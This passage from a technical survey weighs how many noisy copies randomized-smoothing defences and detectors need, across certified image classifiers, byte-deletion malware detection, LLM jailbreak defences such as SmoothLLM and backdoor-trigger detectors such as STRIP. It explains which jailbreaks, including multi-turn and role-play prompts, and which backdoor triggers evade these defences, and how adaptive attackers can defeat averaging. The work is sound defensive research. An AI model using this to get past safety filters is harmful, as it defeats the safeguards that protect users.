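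A defender can turn the vote into a detector by rejecting any image whose top class has a share below some higher level q. Suppose the detector accepts a clean image as class A and an altered version of it as class B. Applying the formula in reverse, from the altered image back to the original, gives B a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − δ/σ) around the original. That share can be at most 1 − q, because A already has q. Both conditions can hold only if δ is at least

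2σΦ⁻¹(q).

The detector therefore either rejects an image with a smaller alteration or gives it the same label as before. With σ = 0.5 and q = 0.9, this protects against alterations up to 1.28, twice the radius of 0.64 for classification. Tramèr's theorem has the same factor of two. However, the detector also wrongly rejects every clean image whose top class has a share below 90%.

### How the number of copies limits the guarantee

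A certificate needs a reliable lower bound on p. Cohen and colleagues first use 100 noisy copies to guess the top class, then classify 100,000 new ones to estimate its probability. They use new copies because a class may lead in the first sample by luck, which would bias an estimate made from the same copies.

Even a unanimous vote leaves some doubt about p. If the true probability is p, all n copies agree with probability pⁿ. Any p below 0.001^(1/n) would make unanimity less likely than one in 1,000, so at 99.9% confidence p is at least 0.001^(1/n). This limits the radius, even for a classifier that always returns the same class and so has no true limit:

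| Copies, all in agreement | Lower limit for p | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.003σ |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.8σ |

With σ = 0.25, even 100,000 copies can't certify a radius above 0.95. A defender who wants a larger radius usually has to increase the noise, because adding copies extends the radius slowly.

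More noise lowers accuracy, and using more copies does not recover the loss. With σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues correctly classified 65% of ImageNet photographs using 100 copies, compared with 67% in their certification runs, which used 100,000. Sampling error therefore reduced accuracy by only about two percentage points, even though the smaller vote abstained on 12% of photographs. The smoothed classifier would evidently have got most of those wrong anyway. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 lowered accuracy by 23 points, and that loss is part of the error floor.

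A network that has never seen noise tends to classify noisy copies badly, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. Their networks correctly classified and certified 49% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. Later researchers used diffusion models to remove the noise before classification, and *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best result at a radius of 0.5 had reached 71% by 2023.

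These radii are small compared with the changes many attacks make. In the ImageNet tests by Roth and colleagues, the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 2/255. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the whole change can have a length of 3.04.

*LipNeXt* (2026), whose certificates don't depend on random sampling, objects that smoothing can certify an image wrongly, typically with a probability of up to 0.1%, and that reducing this probability requires significantly more copies. When the vote is unanimous, though, doubling the number of copies reduces the probability from one in a thousand to one in a million at the same radius. A more serious objection is how long certification takes even without the extra copies. Each ImageNet certificate took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, and *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 images takes over 1,500 hours of GPU time. Smaller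 samples can still give useful certificates, as *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes.

### Deleting bytes to detect malware

Bell-curve noise makes no sense for a computer program. Each byte is a whole number from 0 to 255 that may encode part of an instruction, so adding 0.1 to it is meaningless. An attacker can also insert bytes, which shifts everything after them. RS-Del therefore measures an alteration by its edit distance, the smallest number of byte insertions, deletions and replacements that turns the original file into the altered one.

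To make a noisy copy, RS-Del deletes each byte independently with a fixed probability, such as 99.5%. A malware detector then classifies the remaining bytes. Huang and colleagues used MalConv, a neural network that takes raw bytes as input, and trained it on files with bytes deleted in the same way. They classified each file by a vote over 1,000 copies and used another 4,000 to compute the certificate. At a 99.5% deletion rate, each copy keeps only about one byte in 200, but 1,000 copies together include about 99% of the file.

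Deletion also protects against insertions and replacements, because it can remove the bytes that the attacker added. Suppose the attacker replaces r bytes, and write p_del for the deletion probability. A noisy copy loses all r of them with probability p_del^r, and the result is then a copy that the original file could equally have produced. Only the other copies can vote differently. If a share μ of the original file's copies supports the verdict, at least μ − 1 + p_del^r of the altered file's copies must still support it. The majority is safe as long as this is above 1/2, which gives a certified radius of

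log(3/2 − μ) / log(p_del),

rounded down to a whole number of bytes. The same radius holds for any mixture of insertions, deletions and replacements.

If every copy agrees and p_del is 99.5%, the radius is 138 bytes. With 4,000 unanimous copies, the lower limit for μ at 95% confidence reduces this only to 137, and 100 unanimous copies would still certify 126. The number of copies therefore matters much less here than with bell-curve noise. The deletion rate sets the radius, as results on the researchers' main test set show:

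| Deletion rate | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified radius, in bytes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 |

Overall accuracy does not distinguish false alarms from missed malware. Huang and colleagues set the threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.5%, since frequent false alarms annoy users. At that threshold and a deletion rate of 99.5%, RS-Del missed 6.8% of the 6,905 malicious files in the test set (about 470), while the same type of network without deletion missed 1.8% (about 124). RS-Del abstained on only 0.2% of files, so close votes were rare and taking more copies would not recover many of the missed files.

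Deletion reduced accuracy more on a second dataset of files submitted to the VirusTotal scanning service. Accuracy fell from 98.9% to 92.1% at a deletion rate of 97%, and to 86.9% at 99%. The mild losses in the table may therefore depend on the kind of files tested.

#### Protecting one verdict more than the other

Attackers usually want malware to look harmless and have little reason to make harmless files look malicious. Huang and colleagues therefore tried flagging a file when the classifier labeled at least 5% of its copies malicious, instead of half. They adjusted the threshold for labeling each copy malicious to keep the false positive rate at 0.5%. The median guaranteed radius rose from 137 bytes to 578 for malware and fell from 137 to 10 for harmless files. The share of malware missed barely changed, at 6.6%.

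A radius of 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of a typical file in the test set, but edits that small can matter. Huang and colleagues ran a set of hand-written detection rules on a sample of programs, and 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes. An attacker could defeat most such rules with an edit within the radius of some of the certificates.

Many published attacks make much larger changes, so only experiments can show whether the vote helps against them. Results were mixed in tests of attacks with median edit distances from 17 bytes to 2.1 million. For an attack with a median distance of 34,700 bytes, RS-Del cut the attack's success rate from 96.0% to 43.9% on the VirusTotal files, but on the main dataset the rate was higher with RS-Del (85.3%) than without it (57.9%).

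A fixed deletion rate suits some file sizes better than others. Deleting 99.5% of a 1,000-byte file leaves about five bytes, while deleting the same share of a million-byte file leaves about 5,000. *AdaptDel* (2025) lets the rate depend on the input and reports a better balance between accuracy and certified distance over a wider range of inputs. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) describes later methods that vote over chunks of a file or certify detectors of malicious PDFs. The paper's own method masks features of a program and adds noise to them, instead of doing this to the raw bytes.

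### Changing the characters in a prompt

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a language model answer a request that it would normally refuse. GCG, a well-known automated attack from 2023, appends a string of apparently meaningless characters to the request. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that randomly changing 5% to 20% of the characters in this string usually cut the attack's success rate by at least half.

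SmoothLLM turns this fragility into a defence:

1. It makes several copies of the prompt and randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each.
2. The language model answers every copy.
3. A separate check decides whether each answer complies with a harmful request.
4. The majority decides whether the final answer should be a compliant one, and SmoothLLM returns a randomly chosen answer that agrees with the majority.

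The same vote can serve as a detector. *AlignTree* (2025) tested one version for comparison, which treats a prompt as harmful if the model refuses most of ten altered copies.

Robey and colleagues measured how often GCG succeeded with only two copies and 10% of the characters changed:

| Model | No defence | Characters inserted | Characters replaced | One block replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98.0% | 19.1% | 13.9% | 39.8% |
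| Llama 2 | 52.0% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 11.0% |

They attribute these gains to one extra query, but the defence also alters both copies, so voting may account for little of the improvement. The effect of adding more copies is clearer. With more than six copies and individually replaced characters, the attack success rate fell below 1% for both models.

The vote also depends on the check in step 3. When Robey and colleagues changed 20% of the characters and used four copies or fewer, attacks sometimes appeared more successful than with smaller changes. The model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and the automatic judge counted this as compliance. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) found that SmoothLLM worked better when a safety model judged the answers than when the check looked for set phrases. Using a safety model means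 running a second language model in a defence that already needs about ten passes.

#### A guarantee that depends on the attack

Robey and colleagues also give a guarantee, but it assumes that the adversarial suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails if at least k of the suffix's characters change and works otherwise. Under this assumption, they can calculate the probability that the attack fails on one altered copy, then use the binomial formula to find the probability that it fails on a majority of copies.

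Suppose a prompt has 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix (the average lengths for Llama 2). If the suffix fails once eight of its characters are changed, and SmoothLLM replaces 10% of the prompt's characters, the attack fails on a single copy with probability 0.78. A majority vote over ten copies, with ties counted as safe, defeats it with probability 0.99.

The certificate of Cohen and colleagues needs no such assumption, because the lower limit for p comes from the votes. A defender using SmoothLLM can't tell whether a new prompt is k-unstable. Real attacks are also unlikely to start failing at one exact number of changed characters. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this sharp cutoff with a probability, estimated from data on how attack success declines as more characters change. This is more realistic, but the guarantee holds only for attacks that behave like those in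 the data, and the tests covered only models with seven billion parameters.

#### Harm to ordinary requests

Random typing errors also make harmless questions harder to answer. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Robey and colleagues used 20 copies of each question and changed 5% of the characters in each copy. Accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. Adding copies is unlikely to recover much of this loss, because every copy contains errors.

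Tests by other researchers suggest that the harm can be greater. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) reports two sets of results in which SmoothLLM lowered one measure of general ability by 48% and 69%, and another by 8% and 14%.

Several defences therefore change the wording while trying to preserve the meaning. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) votes over paraphrases, summaries and similar rewrites, and a trained component chooses the kind of rewrite for each prompt. It reports that this method balances safety and ordinary performance better than the other defences it tested. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) continues this approach by disrupting the prompt and then repairing it.

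### Comparing the answers

*JailGuard* (2023) describes a detector that creates variants of a prompt or an image, sends each to the model, and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. It flags the input if the difference exceeds a threshold. Variants of an ordinary question should all receive similar answers, but an attack that works on only some variants produces a mixture of compliance and refusal.

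The detector has 18 ways to alter an input, of which 16 are random and two use the input's meaning to choose what to change. The type of alteration greatly affects which attacks the detector catches, so by default it combines several types. Making more altered copies would not reveal an attack that succeeds on all of them.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later tests confirm that voting over altered characters works against meaningless suffixes but show little benefit against other jailbreaks. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of jailbreak defences, tested SmoothLLM on Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. The defence reduced the success rate of GCG from 13% to 2%. But across nine kinds of attack, the average success rate rose from 23.7% with no defence to 30.3% with SmoothLLM.

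The whole increase came from one kind of attack, a set of prompts that spread a harmful request over several turns of conversation. SmoothLLM raised their success rate from 22.7% to 89.3%. Without that set, the average would be 23.0% with SmoothLLM and 23.8% with no defence. It is therefore fairer to say that SmoothLLM made little difference to most attacks and did very badly on one than to say that it generally makes models less safe.

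*SoK* also lists SmoothLLM among the defences with relatively high false positive rates. The paper's ranking scores imply that SmoothLLM flagged roughly 11% to 13% of a set of harmless prompts written to look harmful. Ordinary traffic contains fewer such prompts, so the false positive rate there should be lower, but a safety filter's accuracy matters most on these prompts.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026) tested voting defences on six newer open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. It used 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, such as role-play scenarios, taken from public sources and not tailored to any defence. SmoothLLM used ten copies of each prompt, and semantic smoothing used seven rewrites. A third method, self-denoised smoothing, hides 30% of the words in each of seven copies and asks the model to fill in the gaps.

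| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Semantic smoothing | Self-denoised smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 32% | 36% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 62.5% | 28% |
| Average of all six | 13.3% | 15.2% | 16.0% | 10.7% |

The fall from 56% to 28% for Granite is too large to be explained by chance, so hiding and refilling words helped that model. The rise from 24% to 38% for Phi-4 is weaker evidence of harm, because a difference of that size would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and Pratap and colleagues made 30 such comparisons without correcting for how many they made.

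They attribute the weak results to the nature of the prompts. SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that changing a few characters breaks the attack, but a role-play scenario keeps its meaning despite some typing errors, and a faithful paraphrase preserves the harmful request. With semantic smoothing, the votes on each prompt tended to be almost all safe or almost all unsafe, so there was little within-input variance for averaging to remove.

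Semantic smoothing failed because its rewrites did not make the model refuse, not because it used too few copies. It used seven, and Pratap and colleagues calculate that a unanimous vote needs at least six to show, with a two-sided 95% confidence interval, that the true majority is on the same side.

Robey and colleagues had reported better results in 2023 against PAIR, an attack that uses one language model to write readable jailbreaks for another. SmoothLLM halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 and reduced it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. The newer tests don't contradict those figures, because they used different models and prompts, but they show that the benefit doesn't extend to readable jailbreaks in general.

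In the 2026 tests, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of defence. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts with no defence, so voting could not improve their results. SmoothLLM raised the attack success rate on one of them, DeepSeek-R1, from zero to 4%.

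## How many copies are worth their cost

Each extra noisy copy takes about as much computation as the one before but removes less error. The variance of an average score is b² + w²/n, so going from n copies to n + 1 lowers it by w²/(n(n + 1)). For the invented detector with D = 3, b = 1 and w = 2, the second copy lowers the variance by 2 and the eleventh by only 0.036. The table shows how quickly the computation needed to avoid an error rises.

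| Change in the number of copies | Error rate, threshold midway | Extra model runs per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 25.1% to 19.3% | 17 |
| 2 to 4 | 19.3% to 14.4% | 41 |
| 4 to 10 | 14.4% to 10.2% | 140 |
| 10 to 25 | 10.2% to 8.2% | 730 |
| 25 to 100 | 8.2% to 7.1% | 6,700 |

The best number of copies, n, depends on L, the number of model runs the defender would use to prevent one error. Beyond about ten copies, this detector's error rate exceeds its floor by roughly 0.39/n. The defender therefore wants to minimise n + 0.39L/n, which is lowest when n = √(0.39L). That gives about 20 copies when L is 1,000 and about 200 when L is 100,000.

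When attacks are rare, nearly all the errors avoided are false alarms, so L should mostly reflect the harm a false alarm does. A missed attack would have to be thousands of times as harmful to matter as much.

### Delay, computation and memory

A graphics processor works on many inputs at once, so if one small image leaves most of it idle, a batch of ten copies may take little longer than one. The processor still does ten times the arithmetic, and a busy server has no idle capacity for the extra work. A server that can classify 1,000 images a second at full load can handle only about 91 if it also has to run ten copies of each. Energy use also depends more on the total arithmetic than on the delay.

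Batching takes memory because the processor must hold the intermediate results for every copy in the batch. Splitting 50 copies into five batches of ten cuts that memory to a fifth, but the batches then have to run one after another.

Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, measured running time and graphics memory on CIFAR-10. Their detector, which runs the network once and compares an image's neighbours in two representations, took 0.120 seconds per image and used 2.04 GB. The detector of Zhang and colleagues, which averages a diffusion model's output over noise levels, took 0.115 seconds but used 11.8 GB.

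Kaul and colleagues attribute high memory use to processing several copies at once. But the detector they give as an example used only 0.60 GB of graphics memory, so copies can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues' detector also has to load a diffusion model, which takes up memory even for a single copy.

### STRIP and its stopping rule

The clearest published advice on choosing the number of copies comes from work on a related problem, backdoor attacks. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with a model's training so that the model gives an answer the attacker chose whenever an input contains a trigger, such as a small square in the corner of a picture, and behaves normally otherwise. The trigger can be large and visible, unlike the slight alterations in an adversarial example.

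Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, describe a detector for inputs that contain a trigger:

1. Blend the incoming image with N clean images, drawn at random, to make N copies.
2. Run the model on each copy and calculate the entropy of its class probabilities.
3. Average the N entropies.
4. Flag the image if the average is below a threshold.

Blending a clean image of an 8 with a 5 or a 3 makes the model's prediction uncertain. If the 8 carries a trigger for the answer "7", the model still predicts "7" confidently after blending. This test therefore treats a stable answer as suspicious, the opposite of the noise tests described earlier.

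Gao and colleagues describe the STRIP score as the randomness of the predicted classes, but their formula averages the entropy of each prediction separately. The score therefore measures how uncertain the model is about each blended copy, rather than how much its predictions differ between copies. If the model confidently predicted a different class for every copy, the score would be close to zero and STRIP would flag the image. Because the score is a plain average of N entropies, the variance formula applies to it directly.

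STRIP's main tests used 100 copies of each image, and each test included 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, STRIP missed no triggered images on CIFAR-10 or a set of German traffic signs. It missed 1.85% of handwritten digits with a square trigger.

Gao and colleagues then varied the number of blended copies from 2 to 100 on the traffic signs. With about ten or more, every triggered image had a lower average entropy than every clean one. Making ten copies took 0.1 milliseconds and classifying them as a batch took 6.025 milliseconds, compared with 4.63 milliseconds to classify a single image normally. Classifying the ten copies one at a time would have taken about 46 milliseconds, so batching avoided most of the extra delay.

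The paper gives the time overhead as a factor of 1.32, which is the detection time of 6.125 milliseconds divided by the ordinary classification time of 4.63 milliseconds. If detection starts only after ordinary classification has finished, the total is 10.8 milliseconds, or 2.3 times the ordinary time. Putting the original image in the same batch as its copies would avoid most of the extra wait. The network was tiny, with about 277,000 parameters, and it classified images of 32 by 32 pixels. A large model that already keeps the processor busy would gain much less from batching.

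#### What a defender can learn from the spread of clean scores

A defender usually has no triggered images to test, so Gao and colleagues propose a rule for choosing N that needs only clean ones. The defender increases N until the standard deviation of the clean images' scores stops falling noticeably. On the traffic signs, this rule also gave an N of about ten.

The curve flattens because the w²/N term in the variance becomes small, and the remaining spread comes from differences among clean images. But the error rate can still be well above its floor when the curve looks almost flat. In the invented detector, the standard deviation falls from 2.24 to 1.18 over the first ten copies, and the eleventh lowers it by only 0.015. The error rate at that point is still 10.2%, compared with a floor of 6.7%.

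A defender can do better by using two points on the curve to calculate the limit it approaches, b². The invented detector's variance is 2.0 with four copies and 1.4 with ten. The difference of 0.6 must equal w²(1/4 − 1/10), so w² is 4 and b² is 1.

Neither method measures how far triggered images lie from clean ones. A detector that couldn't recognise a trigger at all would produce the same flattening curve, and the rule would still give a number of copies for it.

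A detector that perfectly separates clean images from attacks in a test will still raise some false alarms in use. If a defender sets the threshold at the lowest of 2,000 clean scores, the next clean image has a 1 in 2,001 chance of scoring below it. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, that would produce about five false alarms for every attack.

### Later tests of STRIP

The traffic-sign result did not carry over to other triggers on the same dataset. In *MISA*, Kiourti, Li and colleagues (2021) trained 132 traffic-sign models with triggers in a fixed place and 12 with triggers that varied. On average, STRIP caught 26.2% of triggered images for the fixed triggers and 16.5% for the varying ones. The detection rate for fixed triggers had a standard deviation of 37 percentage points across models, so STRIP worked well on some triggers and hardly at all on others.

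Kiourti and colleagues found that blending often destroyed the trigger, for example when the clean image was white where the trigger was. Some triggered images had higher entropy than clean ones, and more blends would not have helped detect those.

*Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested STRIP on an Android malware classifier, using 100 copies. Against an ordinary backdoor, the area under the ROC curve was 0.801, but at a 3% false positive rate STRIP missed 97% of triggered apps. The paper suggests that mixing two apps' features, most of which are zero, creates an unrealistic app and makes the classifier unsure even when a trigger is present.

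They also designed a trigger that protects only the attacker's own family of malware. Against this trigger, STRIP's area under the curve fell to between 0.396 and 0.486, which is worse than guessing. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that STRIP was ineffective against triggers that work only on certain classes of input.

Results from 2026 depend just as heavily on the trigger. *STEP* (2026) reports areas under the curve from 0.762 to 1.000 across seven attacks on a speaker-recognition model, averaging 0.904. For models that operate a computer through its screen, *IDEA* (2026) found that STRIP caught 93.7% of one type of trigger, with 1.1% false positives, but no more than 16.9% of any other type. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) adapted the test to models that label every pixel of an image and found it ineffective.

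Changing how the detector makes and scores copies can help more than adding more copies. *When the World Lies* (2026) tested STRIP on models that predict the effects of a machine's actions. Even eight copies per step made it too slow for real-time control. Blending the model's internal representations instead of its inputs took a fraction of the computation and separated clean from triggered inputs perfectly for one trigger. For another, it raised the area under the curve from 0.72 to 1.00, because the trigger's effect was clear in the internal representation but had faded by the time the model chose an action.

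### Stopping when the answer is clear

Using a fixed number of copies takes as much computation for an obvious input as for a doubtful one. In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test, which checks the evidence after each observation and stops once there is enough to decide.

Suppose each copy gives the right verdict with probability 0.8, whether the input is clean or manipulated. Each vote then multiplies the odds in favour of its side by 0.8/0.2, or 4. Opposing votes cancel, so only the difference between the two counts matters. If clean and manipulated inputs were equally likely to begin with, a lead of four votes gives odds of 4⁴, or 256 to 1.

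If the detector stops as soon as one side leads by four votes, its error rate is 1/257, or 0.4%. Each copy moves the lead towards the right answer by an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 votes. When the detector stops, the lead averages 4 × (1 − 2/257) = 3.97 votes in that direction, so the detector uses an average of 3.97/0.6 = 6.6 copies. A fixed majority vote has an error rate of 0.42% with 15 copies and 0.26% with 17, so stopping early uses less than half as many copies for a similar error rate.

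The saving in copies is an average across inputs. About 41% of inputs need only four copies, but 3% need 16 or more. When a copy is equally likely to vote either way, the detector uses 16 copies on average and its verdict is no better than chance. A system with a time limit therefore needs a maximum number of copies and a rule for inputs that reach it.

Running one copy at a time also loses the benefit of batching. As a compromise, the defender can run copies in batches of four and check the lead after each batch. With the same lead of four, this takes an average of 7.5 copies in 1.9 batches, and the error is 0.3%. The defender runs about one more copy than when checking after every copy, but waits for about two batches instead of six or seven separate runs.

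Stopping early does not change the error floor. If each noisy copy of an input has only a 20% chance of giving the right result, the detector still stops after 6.6 copies on average, and its final result is wrong 99.6% of the time.

### Saving copies for doubtful inputs

A two-stage test is simpler to run. It makes a few noisy copies of every input and makes more only if the result is doubtful. Since almost all live traffic is clean, the total compute depends mainly on how many clean inputs pass the first stage without needing more copies.

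The earlier detector flags 2% of the copies of a clean input and 30% of the copies of a manipulated one. If it checks 20 copies and rejects the input when at least three are flagged, it has 0.7% false positives and 3.5% misses. It can use fewer copies by checking ten first and accepting the input if none is flagged. Otherwise, it checks ten more and rejects the input if at least three of the 20 are flagged. About 82% of clean inputs pass at the first stage, so clean inputs need only 11.8 copies on average. False positives fall to 0.6%, but misses rise to 5.3% because some manipulated inputs get through the first ten copies without a flag.

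Using 12 copies for every input would take about the same amount of computation but be less accurate. If the detector required at least two of the 12 copies to be flagged, it would wrongly flag 2.3% of clean inputs and miss 8.5% of adversarial ones.

The first stage can be any quick check, with or without noisy copies. If it takes c₁ model runs and sends a share r of inputs to a second test that takes c₂ runs, the average number of runs per input is c₁ + rc₂. With a second test of 100 runs, sending on 5% of clean inputs adds an average of five runs per clean input, while sending on 70% adds 70.

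The detector in *MISA* is close to the high end of that range. It first calculates which parts of an image contributed most to the model's answer and looks for an unusual pattern. If it finds one, it copies the suspicious part into 100 clean images and flags the input when this switches the model to the same answer on at least half of them. About 70% of clean images go on to this second check, and calculating the contributions is itself slow. Kiourti and colleagues report that the whole detector takes about 91 times as long as ordinary classification.

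It caught 99.3% of traffic signs with fixed triggers, but falsely flagged 18.7% of clean ones. Across 23 models, removing the first check raised false positives from 12.7% to 19.1% and cut misses from 2.2% to 0.6%. The first check therefore makes the detector more accurate on clean images, but avoids less than a third of the second-stage tests.

### Cheaper certificates

Certification takes far more copies than detection, commonly 100,000 per input, because it needs a reliable lower limit on the probability p of the most common answer. Many inputs don't need that much precision. Suppose the noise has σ = 0.5 and the defender only wants to know whether the certified radius R is at least 0.5. Since R = σΦ⁻¹(p), the defender needs to check whether p is at least 84.1%.

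Suppose the defender guesses the leading class from separate copies, and 40 new copies all agree with the guess. The defender can then say with 99.9% confidence that p, the probability that a noisy copy is assigned to that class, is above 84.1%. If p were 84.1% or less, all 40 copies would agree less than once in a thousand tries. For an input whose true p is 85%, the defender needs about 17,000 copies for an even chance of proving that p is above 84.1%. If both inputs get 100,000 copies, most of the work on the first is wasted.

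If the defender recalculated an ordinary confidence limit after every copy and stopped once it was good enough, the total chance of a false certificate would exceed 0.1%, because each check is another chance to be misled by luck. One remedy is to fix the number of checks in advance and divide the 0.1% among them. With ten checks, each is allowed a 0.01% chance of error, and the number of unanimous copies needed rises from 40 to 54.

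Since 2022, researchers have developed methods that choose the sample size for each input, and confidence limits that remain valid however often the defender checks them. These methods use fewer copies when the certificate is easy to prove or clearly unattainable. Borderline cases still need many copies, and stopping early usually proves a smaller radius than a full sample would have.

### One noisy copy, or none

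The strongest case against averaging is a detector whose score barely depends on which random noise is drawn. Wu, Arora and colleagues built one that makes a single noisy copy (*Beating Attackers At Their Own Games*, 2021). For several likely classes, it uses the gradients an attacker would use to take a small attack step, then records the direction in which the network's internal features move. It does this for the incoming image, the noisy copy and a similar clean image of the predicted class, and compares the directions. They should agree if the incoming image is clean.

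The area under the ROC curve averaged 0.979 on CIFAR-10 and 0.986 on ImageNet across five attacks. Wu and colleagues also tried up to five noisy copies against a one-step attack, which raised the area only from 0.996 to 0.997 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.995 to 0.997 on ImageNet. Examining four classes instead of one helped more, raising the area from 0.941 to 0.998 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.982 to 0.995 on ImageNet. Extra computation in this detector is therefore better used to examine more classes than to average over more copies.

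Even with one noisy copy, the detector needs many model runs. With four classes and three images, it needs 12 gradient calculations, 12 runs on the shifted images, and 3 runs to classify the images themselves. If a gradient calculation takes about as long as an ordinary run, the total is equivalent to 27 runs, which is similar to a test that averages 25 noisy copies. The defender could save some work by storing results for the clean reference images.

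Wu and colleagues also compared their detector with an older noise score, using only one copy for the older score. On ImageNet, the older score's area under the curve was between 0.50 and 0.69. This comparison provides little evidence about averaging, because a very noisy score should improve with more copies, and they did not test the older score with 50.

Other detectors do most of their computation in advance, during training. In *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a separate network to recognise manipulated images. They measured the alterations made by a simple attack, generated many variations on them, and added these to half of the training images. The trained network needs no noisy copies. It processed 100 ImageNet images in 4.85 seconds, while the diffusion-based detector of Zhang and colleagues took 396.81 seconds.

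The slower, diffusion-based detector had a larger area under the curve than the trained network on six of eight gradient-based attacks, but always by less than 0.01. On five attacks that used generative models, the trained network scored between 0.922 and 0.988, while the diffusion-based detector scored between 0.151 and 0.967. At 0.151, the detector usually rated manipulated images as less suspicious than clean ones. Averaging over more copies at the same noise levels would not correct that.

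Published times are hard to compare across papers. For the diffusion-based detector, Wang and colleagues report about 4 seconds per image, while Kaul and colleagues measured 0.115 seconds. Kaul and colleagues used CIFAR-10 images, which are much smaller, and the detector uses fewer noise levels for them. Hardware and batch size can also change the time, so a defender needs to time the detector on the system that will run it.

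### Choosing the number from a pilot sample

A pilot test can replace most of this guesswork:

1. Collect a few hundred clean inputs and a few hundred manipulated ones, covering the kinds of input and attack that matter. Make 50 noisy copies of each and save every score.
2. For each group, estimate w² as the average variance among copies of the same input. The variance of the 50-copy averages is b² + w²/50, so subtract w²/50 from it to get b².
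3. Simulate smaller tests by taking 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 of the saved scores for each input. For each number, set the threshold on half of the clean inputs and measure both error rates on the other inputs.
4. Compare the errors avoided at each step with the cost of the extra runs. If even 50 copies leave too many errors and the estimated floor is no better, change the noise or the score.
5. Time the chosen number on the real hardware under normal load, and record the slowest cases as well as the average.
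6. Set the final threshold with that number of copies on a large new set of clean inputs, then check it on another.

With 300 inputs in each group, the pilot takes 30,000 model runs. Saving the individual scores lets the defender try averages, medians, votes and early stopping without running the model again. The defender also doesn't have to assume that the scores follow a bell curve, which matters when a few unusual inputs cause most of the errors.

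The pilot is too small to confirm a false positive rate below 0.1%. Doing so at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 clean inputs with no false alarms, and more copies of the same 300 inputs cannot substitute for them. Measured miss rates are also uncertain. A 10% miss rate measured on 300 manipulated inputs has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. Comparisons between different numbers of copies are more precise because they use the same inputs.

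Published counts are a rough starting point. They depend more on what the copies are for than on how difficult the inputs are, and few papers tested whether fewer copies would have worked as well. *TimeGuard* (2026), for example, adapted several backdoor detectors to forecasting, including STRIP and TeCo. It kept STRIP's 100 blends but measured the spread of the forecasts, since a forecast has no class probabilities. For TeCo, which compares how a model's outputs change under different kinds of alteration, it used 16 copies, from four kinds of alteration at four strengths each.

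| Defence | Copies per input | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 1 | Measure the change in class probabilities |
| Wu and colleagues | 1 | Compare the directions of attack steps |
| SmoothLLM | 2 to 20 | Vote on whether to answer a prompt |
| BATER | 4 runs with random weights | Compare hidden outputs with those of clean images |
| STRIP in *When the World Lies* | 8 | Check whether a chosen action stays the same |
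| TeCo in *TimeGuard* | 16 | Compare reactions to different alterations |
| Zhang and colleagues | 20 or 50, one per noise level | Average a diffusion model's output |
| Stoica and colleagues | 25 | Find the median and spread of a score |
| Lao and colleagues | 9 to 49 | Average features to recover the right label |
| Feinman and colleagues | 50 runs with dropout | Measure the variance of the outputs |
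| Huang, Wang and Wang | 50 | Summarise drops in confidence |
| STRIP, as Gao and colleagues tested it | 100, with 10 enough for traffic signs | Average the entropy of predictions |
| Roth and colleagues | 256 per type and strength of noise | Average changes in class scores |
| Cao and Gong | 1,000 | Vote on the label |
| RS-Del | 1,000, plus 4,000 for a certificate | Vote on whether a file is malware |
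| Cohen and colleagues | 100 to 10,000, or 100,000 for a certificate | Vote on the label and prove a radius |

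## Attackers who know that the detector averages

A pilot test measures how well a detector catches the manipulated inputs in the sample. Someone who knows how the detector works can make inputs unlike any in the sample, and averaging over more copies may do little to stop them. The argument for this has three premises:

1. As the number of copies grows, the average score approaches a fixed value m(x), which depends only on the input, the model and the kind of noise.
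2. An attacker who knows the model and the kind of noise can also make noisy copies and estimate m(x). The attacker can then look for an alteration that fools the model while keeping m(x) on the clean side of the threshold.
3. Extra copies bring the score closer to m(x) but do not change m(x).

If all three hold, extra copies make the detector steadier without making it harder to fool.

The variance formula gives the effect of averaging on the score, so the dispute is about what the attacker can do. The attacker fails if no suitable alteration exists within the permitted size, and a certificate for randomised smoothing proves that none does. The attacker also fails if one exists but is too hard to find, perhaps because the model is secret.

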